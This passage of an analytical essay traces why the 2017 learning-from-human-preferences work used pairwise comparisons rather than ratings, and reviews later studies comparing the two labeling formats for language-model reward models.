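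Christiano was less certain in another post, *Efficient feedback*, which proposes training a function to predict people's ratings of a system's answers. He writes that it's unclear whether the function should give absolute scores or judge the relative merit of several answers. He sees an advantage in comparisons because people may want to become stricter as the system improves. Scores would then need constant adjustment, while the same model of comparisons would still work. This differs from ordinary scale drift because the raters change their standards on purpose.

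Neither post mentions a study of how people label data. Bloggers often leave out references, so the omission alone is weak evidence. But *Efficient feedback* has a section on how the proposed research would differ from existing work, and it recommends experimenting with different kinds of feedback to find the most efficient. Someone who knew that search researchers had already run such experiments would have had good reason to mention them there.

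### How the 2017 system collected and used comparisons

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

The reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each moment of behavior, and a clip's total is the sum of its predicted rewards. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two clips' totals into P, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2. If the person chose clip 1, training adjusts the network to reduce −log P, the same loss that RankNet had used to rank web pages. The team recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two totals together, and discarded pairs that people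 couldn't compare.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the predicted chance to

0.9·P + 0.05

Suppose clip 1's total is five points higher than clip 2's. The basic formula gives clip 1 a 99.3 percent chance of being chosen, and the adjusted formula gives it 94.4 percent. If a distracted contractor picks clip 2, the loss is 5.0 under the basic formula but only 2.9 under the adjusted one. The adjustment therefore limits how much one careless answer can distort the reward model. The 10 percent figure is an assumption about labelers rather than a measured error rate.

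This design avoids much of the labeling time that had been a drawback of comparisons in search. Crowd workers who compared web pages spent about half a minute per pair, mostly on reading, but a person can watch two short clips in a few seconds. The team also didn't need a full ranking, because the reward model can score clips that nobody has compared. They trained about three versions of the model on different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs on which the versions disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way reduced performance on some tasks, but one of the simulated robots still learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

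Comparisons also leave the zero of the scale unknown, but that matters little for this kind of training. If all attempts last equally long, adding the same amount to the reward at every moment doesn't change which behavior is best. The team had removed variable-length attempts because the moment an attempt ended could reveal information about the task, not because of the unknown zero.

The reward model gives every clip a single total instead of using the game from Christiano's blog post. This means it can't represent a cycle of preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the best fit gives all three clips the same total. The team therefore departed from Christiano's argument about optimization but kept his argument about the rater.

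### "We found"

Christiano and colleagues write that they used comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They add that this was especially true for the simulated robots and for new behaviors such as the backflip. The quoted sentence appears in both the preprint and the version they presented at the NIPS conference in December 2017.

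The preprint's introduction also claims that comparisons were easier to provide "in some domains" and equally useful for learning what people prefer. The conference version's shorter introduction omits this claim, probably for lack of space rather than because of a change of mind, since that version keeps the stronger statement about consistency.

The word "found" suggests that someone on the team tried both formats, but the paper reports no results from people who gave ratings, so it doesn't show how large the difference was, how many people noticed it, or what "consistent" means. Two people might have scored the same clip differently, or one person's scores might have changed over time. The paper gives more detail about clip length. Clips shorter than one to two seconds took about as long to judge as clips of that length, since people needed time to understand what was happening. Longer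 clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame.

Some of the evidence for consistency may have come from the researchers' own labeling. They provided all the comparisons for the new behaviors, and one of them labeled two of the standard robot tasks because the team was short of time. If the evidence did come from their labeling, the finding resembles Christiano's earlier thought experiment, except that the researchers were actually judging clips. Their expectations could also have affected the finding, since at least one of them already believed comparisons would be easier.

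The pattern they describe is plausible. In an Atari game, a rater can see points scored and lives lost, which provide a rough common unit. A rater watching a robot halfway through an awkward backflip has no such unit, and so has no clear basis for choosing between a 3 and a 5. The results for the clarity of generated text also fit this pattern.

The paper does contain some indirect evidence about noise in human comparisons. The team also trained systems on answers from a program that had access to the true reward and always picked the clip with more of it. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. On most of the games, 5,500 human answers did about as well as 5,500 of the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer of the program's. The team suggest that mistakes,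 disagreement between contractors and the uneven timing of their answers could explain the gap.

These results show that human comparisons were good enough to train on, but not how well the same people's ratings would have worked. Each human result also comes from a single training run. The one exception, a four-legged robot called Ant, shows that the instructions can matter more than the noise. The team had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn faster.

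### A test with a perfect labeler

The team ran one experiment comparing scores with comparisons, in which a program, rather than people, gave the answers. In one condition, the program reported which of two clips had the higher true reward, and the team trained the reward model on these answers as usual. In the other, the program reported each clip's true total reward, and the team trained the reward model to predict that total by minimizing squared error. They used 700 answers and five training runs for each robot task, and 5,500 answers and three runs for each game.

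| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Comparisons worked much better than scores |
| Atari games | The formats often differed, but neither was consistently better |

Comparisons worked better for the robots even though the program's scores were exact and contained everything in its comparisons and more. The team think this is probably because the rewards varied a lot in size, which makes them hard to predict. Suppose the reward model predicts 0 for a clip worth 2, and 100 for a clip worth 110. The squared errors are 4 and 100, so training concentrates on the second clip, even though the model has missed all of the reward in the first and less than a tenth of it in the second. With comparisons, the model only has to put the clips in the right order, with a large enough gap between them.

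For the Atari games, the team reduced each reward to little more than its sign, so a large gain counted the same as a small one. This removed most of the variation in size, and comparisons no longer had a clear advantage. The team couldn't do this for the robots because the size of the reward matters there.

In this experiment, the program calculated a score for each clip and compared two clips by reporting which score was higher. The experiment therefore shows that, for the robots, training on the order of these scores worked better than training on their exact values. It can't show that people are more consistent when they compare, because the program was perfectly consistent in both formats.

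Someone with human ratings could also turn them into comparisons, as Burges and colleagues had done with graded web pages. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a pairwise loss, but not for asking people for pairwise labels. Ratings from 1 to 10 would also vary much less in size than the robots' true rewards, so the original problem might be milder with human ratings.

Christiano and colleagues present the experiment as a check on how comparisons affect performance, separate from their main reason for using comparisons.

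### What the team cited

The preprint's 45 references include none of the search or crowdsourcing experiments that tested comparisons against ratings. They leave out the work of Carterette, Kazai, Shah and their colleagues, as well as the translation evaluations and Joachims's research on clicks.

The 2017 paper's reference list includes Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, a book by Luce and a paper by Shepard, both psychologists, and Elo's book on chess ratings. The team cite all four to explain how the reward model turns scores into predicted choices, not as evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate. In the rule named after Luce and Shepard, the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. With two options, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Elo's system also uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will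 win. The list doesn't include Thurstone, who did more than anyone to make comparison a method of measurement.

Most of the paper's relevant citations are to work on preference-based reinforcement learning. The team write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues, who had used comparisons of short pieces of behavior. They therefore didn't invent the format, and if the labeling experiments influenced them, that influence could have come through these papers.

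But citations connect these papers only weakly to the labeling experiments. The 2012 paper by Akrour and colleagues cites no test of comparisons against ratings. It cites Brochu's 2007 paper, but that paper supports its argument against ratings only with works on statistics and economics.

Christiano and colleagues also cite Brochu directly, but for a paper on designing animations, not for the 2007 paper or the 2010 tutorial that set out the case against ratings. The animation tool inferred preferences from ratings, so a reader of the animation paper would have seen that a program can learn preferences without asking for direct comparisons.

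### How much the missing citations prove

Researchers don't cite everything that influences them. Machine-learning conferences limit the length of papers, and a researcher may think an idea is too familiar to need a source. The team might also have heard about the labeling experiments in conversation. Researchers may cite work that didn't influence them, too, if they choose a method first and look up its history later. The team could have added the Bradley-Terry reference this way.

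Still, if the team knew of these experiments, they had a good reason to cite them. Their main reason for using comparisons is a claim about people for which they give no data, and one line citing the earlier experiments would have supported it.

Suppose that a team influenced by the experiments would omit citations to them 30 percent of the time, and that a team that wasn't influenced would omit them 95 percent of the time. If both cases seemed equally likely at first, the missing citations should lower the chance of influence from 50 percent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95), or 24 percent. If an influenced team would omit them 60 percent of the time, the chance is 39 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they show that missing citations alone make influence less likely without ruling it out. The blog posts and the words "we found" lower the chance further, because they offer a reason for using comparisons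 that doesn't involve the experiments.

Christiano and Shah were both at the University of California, Berkeley, in these years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives Berkeley as Christiano's affiliation, and Bergal (2019) describes him as a recent graduate of its theory group. Shah's group published its Mechanical Turk experiments in 2014. Christiano could easily have heard of them, but many people at a large university never read one another's papers. The team's DeepMind members could have learned about comparisons from Google, which owned DeepMind and used side-by-side tests to evaluate its search engine. Neither connection is evidence that anyone on the team drew on the experiments or on Google's tests.

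Other accounts from the team don't mention a labeling study. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the public announcement of the work, describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". It also reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand and got a less elegant result. This explains why the team wanted human judgments but not why they wanted comparisons.

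In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), three of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, define reward modeling in terms of user feedback in general. They mention preferences alongside other kinds of feedback, such as scores and demonstrations. They thus treated comparisons as one way to build a reward model, not as part of the definition.

The documents best support the view that the team came to trust comparisons through independent rediscovery, and that preference-based reinforcement learning influenced how they collected them. "Rediscovery" may be slightly too strong, because the idea that comparisons are easier was already common in the work they built on. It is plausible that the paper and the earlier labeling experiments took their mathematics from a common source in psychology, but there is little evidence that this source led the team to choose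 comparisons. The labeling experiments may also have influenced the team directly, but the documents can be explained without that influence.

### Would the design have been different without the labeling experiments?

The 2017 system would probably have used comparisons even if nobody had tested them against ratings in search or crowdsourcing. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, would still have existed. Researchers would probably still have built robots that learn from preferences, because the reasons they gave did not come from these tests. Christiano could have written the same blog posts, and the team could have tried both formats and noticed the same difference.

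The experiments could still have made comparisons seem like a safe choice. But that general belief didn't depend on them, since Joachims and Brochu had both stated it before the Microsoft experiment with search assessors.

Other changes to the history would have mattered more. Without the work of Wilson and colleagues, the team might have asked people to compare whole attempts instead of short clips, as Akrour and colleagues had. The team estimated in the preprint that using clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. If the team had found that people gave consistent scores easily, they would have lost their main reason for using comparisons. They could then have collected ratings and, for the robots, still trained the reward model on how the ratings ordered the clips.

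The labeling experiments might have changed how the team tested their choice. A pilot study of the kind that Shah and colleagues recommended would have been quick. At three to five seconds per answer, one person could compare 200 pairs of clips in 10 to 17 minutes. If ratings took no longer per answer, rating all 400 clips would take another 20 to 33 minutes. If a few people had done both tasks twice, the team could have measured whether, and by how much, direct comparisons were more consistent than preferences inferred from their ratings.

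## Studies that compared the formats on language model outputs

In the 2017 experiments, a contractor watched two clips, each a second or two long, and answered within a few seconds. People who label data for language models may have to read two answers of several hundred words each, and one answer can be more accurate while the other is clearer or more complete. The earlier evidence for comparisons came mostly from web pages, short texts, images and simple perceptual tasks, so it may not apply to such answers.

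### Why developers adopted comparisons

In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarize online posts, using a reward model fitted to comparisons of summaries. They used human judgments because automatic measures of summary quality are poor substitutes, and they took the comparison format from earlier reward modeling. Their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent.

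Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general instructions in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. To collect comparisons faster, they had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7, but the researchers trained the reward model on the rankings.

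For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because the format let them collect a wider variety of prompts. Their labelers also marked how much better the chosen answer was. When people later evaluated the finished models, their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.37 and 0.55.

The agreement rates in the first two papers are close to the 74.5 percent of the Microsoft search assessors, but none of the three papers cites that experiment or those of Kazai, Shah and their colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues trace their training method to research on ranking search results, but they don't cite that research as evidence about labelers. Some later papers do cite older tests of labeling formats. For example, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) cites Yannakakis and Hallam's experiments with children's games.

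### Lawyers and long documents

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons on long professional documents. Fifty-one practicing lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The researchers prompted the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each task. For each task, a lawyer either compared all three pairs of answers or scored the three answers with a rubric, a task-specific checklist that adds points for required elements and subtracts points for faults.

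| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |

The first row is a fair comparison because it counts pairs in both formats, with a tie between scores as half a win. The second row shows a much larger gap because pooling greatly improves the accuracy of comparisons. Each pair of quality levels got an average of 17 comparisons per task. If each is right 67 percent of the time, a majority of 17 independent ones will be right about 93 percent of the time. Pooling can't correct rubric scores if the rubric gives points for the wrong things.

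That may have happened here. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on single rubric items, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. They had varied qualities such as depth and nuance, which the rubrics may not have measured well. An overall score from 0 to 10 would have let the lawyers consider these qualities, but the study didn't test one. It therefore shows that comparisons beat these rubrics but doesn't establish that they beat absolute ratings in general.

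The other problem is that the higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which they replaced the lower-quality answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers made 300 comparisons with these new versions. They chose the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 percent when they judged the original pairs.

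Suppose that length has the same effect in either direction. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of all other differences, in percentage points, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. With answers of equal length, they would have chosen the excellent one about 57 percent of the time, which is not far above the rubrics' 54.2 percent. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, though, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Nor is a preference for longer answers always a mistake, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues.

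The time saved also depends on having only three answers, which make only three pairs. At the same speeds, a lawyer with ten answers would need 86 minutes to compare every pair and 47 minutes to score every answer. Sorting the ten answers with about 25 comparisons would take roughly as long as scoring them.

### Translators who used every format

In the side-by-side translation study by Song, Riley and colleagues, the same three professional translators judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between people can't explain the results. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two, with "much better" and "about the same" among the allowed answers.

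The researchers converted the error scores into inferred preferences and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Errors marked side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Plain choice between two | 0.238 | 0.240 |

A plain choice between two translations produced barely more agreement than preferences inferred from separate error scores, even though the systems in each pair were similar in quality, which is when comparisons should help most. Seeing two translations together helped more when translators also marked the errors, especially in German. Song and colleagues suggest that someone who only chooses has to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once, while marking errors makes the reasons for a choice clearer. However,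 the plain choice cost an estimated one-third less than marking errors in single translations.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared pairwise choices with overall ratings. People rated answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. The researchers separately collected comparisons of the same answers, with ties allowed. The order inferred from the ratings differed from the direct comparison in 59 percent of 500 pairs.

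| Ratings imply | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 is better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 is better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

This figure overstates the contradiction, because in about three-quarters of the mismatches one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14 percent of all pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66 percent of the time.

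People using the same format also disagree often. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority vote of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree about 63 percent of the time. This is a rough check, but the similar rates suggest that much of the mismatch between formats is ordinary disagreement between labelers rather than an effect of the format.

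The format could still change what people pay attention to. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while people who rated it marked it down for being dense. The researchers also found that when comparisons and ratings gave different results for a pair, the two answers tended to be closer in quality than those in other pairs.

They then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo rather than people. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each test question, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human evaluators judged whether this answer was better than one from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. When they compared the two answers directly, Alpaca-7B won 33.9 percent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 percent with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1 percent with the one trained on comparisons.

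The advantage of comparisons disappeared when the evaluators rated the answers instead. The reward model trained on ratings improved Alpaca's results by 5 points, and the one trained on comparisons improved them by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favors the reward model trained on the same format. Their results support this for evaluation by comparisons, but for evaluation by ratings, the gap of 0.7 points on 553 test questions could easily be due to chance.

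### Reward models trained on human labels

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers. Labelers first rated each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then chose the better answer in each pair and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

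The preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness ratings (r = 0.90). The two formats agreed much more than in the experiment with Alpaca, probably in part because labelers had just rated both answers when they compared them. The comparisons still added some detail, since the labelers' combined choices favored one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

Labelers agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar answers for each pair, removed pairs on which those answers still differed widely, and dropped pairs with no overall preference. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, but the higher figure doesn't measure how well labelers agree, because the researchers chose which answers to keep based on agreement.

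They used the labels to train versions of a reward model based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One version predicted helpfulness ratings. The others learned from comparisons, and the simplest of them used the same basic loss as the 2017 reward model. If σ is the logistic function and g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, this loss is

−log σ(g)

The researchers tried two ways to include the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The first, which came from *Llama 2*, requires a larger gap for a stronger preference:

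−log σ(g − m)

The second multiplies the loss by the strength:

−m · log σ(g)

If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, the simplest loss is 0.13, however strong the preference was. If the labeler marked "much better", the loss is 1.31 in the margin version and 0.38 in the multiplied version, so both push the model harder to widen the gap. For "slightly better", the margin version gives 0.31 and the multiplied version gives 0.13.

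The table shows how often each model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of answers. The overall figure is the average across four categories of questions.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons with a margin for strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
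| Ratings, then comparisons without strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

Reward models trained on ratings scored slightly higher on RewardBench than those trained on plain comparisons, even though RewardBench tests models on pairs. Adding the strength of each preference to the comparisons almost closed the gap, but only when the loss was multiplied by that strength. The best of the models compared was trained first on ratings and then on comparisons that included preference strength. Further training on plain comparisons did not improve a model already trained on ratings.

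The differences are small, and several could be due to chance. The test may have been somewhat unfair to comparisons, because the researchers left out the 22 percent of samples that had no overall preference. Comparisons should help most on such close pairs, although their labels may have been too noisy to use. Still, the experiment gives no sign that a developer needs comparisons to train a good reward model.

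In 2008, Carterette and colleagues left open whether algorithms learn more from direct preferences than from inferred ones. Early experiments by Wang and colleagues bear on this question. They converted ratings into preferences and found the results "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models. A developer who has labelers' ratings may therefore do better to train on them directly.

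### What a choice leaves out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a labeler can only choose the better of two answers. The labeler will choose "A is better" if A is correct and B is dangerously wrong, if both are correct but B has a spelling mistake, or if both are dangerously wrong but A is more polite.

Absolute ratings distinguish these cases. A labeler could give the two dangerous answers the lowest score, and the developer could exclude both from the training examples. The option in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to mark both answers as invalid serves a similar purpose, but it doesn't help with mediocre answers.

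A reward model fitted to plain comparisons has the same limitation, because comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, and it can fall in a different place for each prompt. For example, the final comparison-based model of Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, while the scores of a model trained on ratings mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meanings of the original scale. A developer who wants to keep only answers above a fixed standard can use scores from the ratings-based model but not from the comparison-based one.

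Whitfill and Slocum argue that a developer can choose the wrong model when comparisons don't record how much better one response is than the other. In their example, model A avoids a serious medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A is far better overall.

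They also prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model a developer would like best. For example, a second developer might care little about medical errors and value A's improvement at 0.1 points. Both developers would label all three pairs the same way, so any method would get the same data from both and treat them alike, even though the first should choose A and the second should choose B.

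The proof assumes that a person always makes the same choice between two answers. Real choices vary, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this variation to estimate how far apart the answers are. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the share of people who choose an answer doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, or an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the model would estimate a similar gap for both pairs.

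They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, and a single comparison can't show how often people would choose each answer. This objection is weaker because a reward model can learn that from many similar pairs. It would still learn only how reliably people choose, not how important the choice is.

As Christiano pointed out, choosing between two bad answers also shows which way to improve even when every answer would get the lowest grade. But the model may improve only in a minor respect, such as politeness, while the serious fault remains.

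### Can people grade their preferences?

People usually reply to these arguments that comparisons don't need a shared scale. But labelers who have to say how much better an answer is may disagree about what counts as "much", just as the search assessors in 2008 didn't agree on when to use "definitely".

Whitfill and Slocum tried to solve this problem by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these hypothetical amounts and divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, much as translation researchers standardize ratings. This corrects for labelers who name larger sums in general, but not for labelers who disagree about which faults are serious.

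A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This shows that the amounts aren't pure noise, but is a weak test of their value for training, since a model trained on amounts should predict them better. The researchers also report that including the amounts in training improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

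There is a little evidence on whether people repeat strong preferences more consistently than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers on a five-point scale and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had first called it "slightly better".

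These rates imply that people repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, strength labels can help a developer find the more reliable comparisons, even if labelers use the scale differently. The researchers used the labels this way, testing models only on pairs with a strong preference. The overall rate shows that comparisons of long answers can be unstable, but without repeated ratings of the same answers, we can't tell whether ratings would be more stable.

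Asking labelers for more than a choice may add little work. Labelers told Whitfill and Slocum that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6 to 10 percent longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports a similar increase for the more demanding task of comparing two long answers and also marking the passages they liked and disliked. This took people 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for a plain choice.

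Labelers probably spend most of the seven minutes reading the answers and thinking about them. The "definitely" buttons slowed the Microsoft assessors by a larger proportion, but their task took only a few seconds. After seven minutes on a pair of long answers, a labeler can add the strength of the preference or a rating for each answer in little extra time, and a developer who distrusts those numbers can still train on the choice alone.
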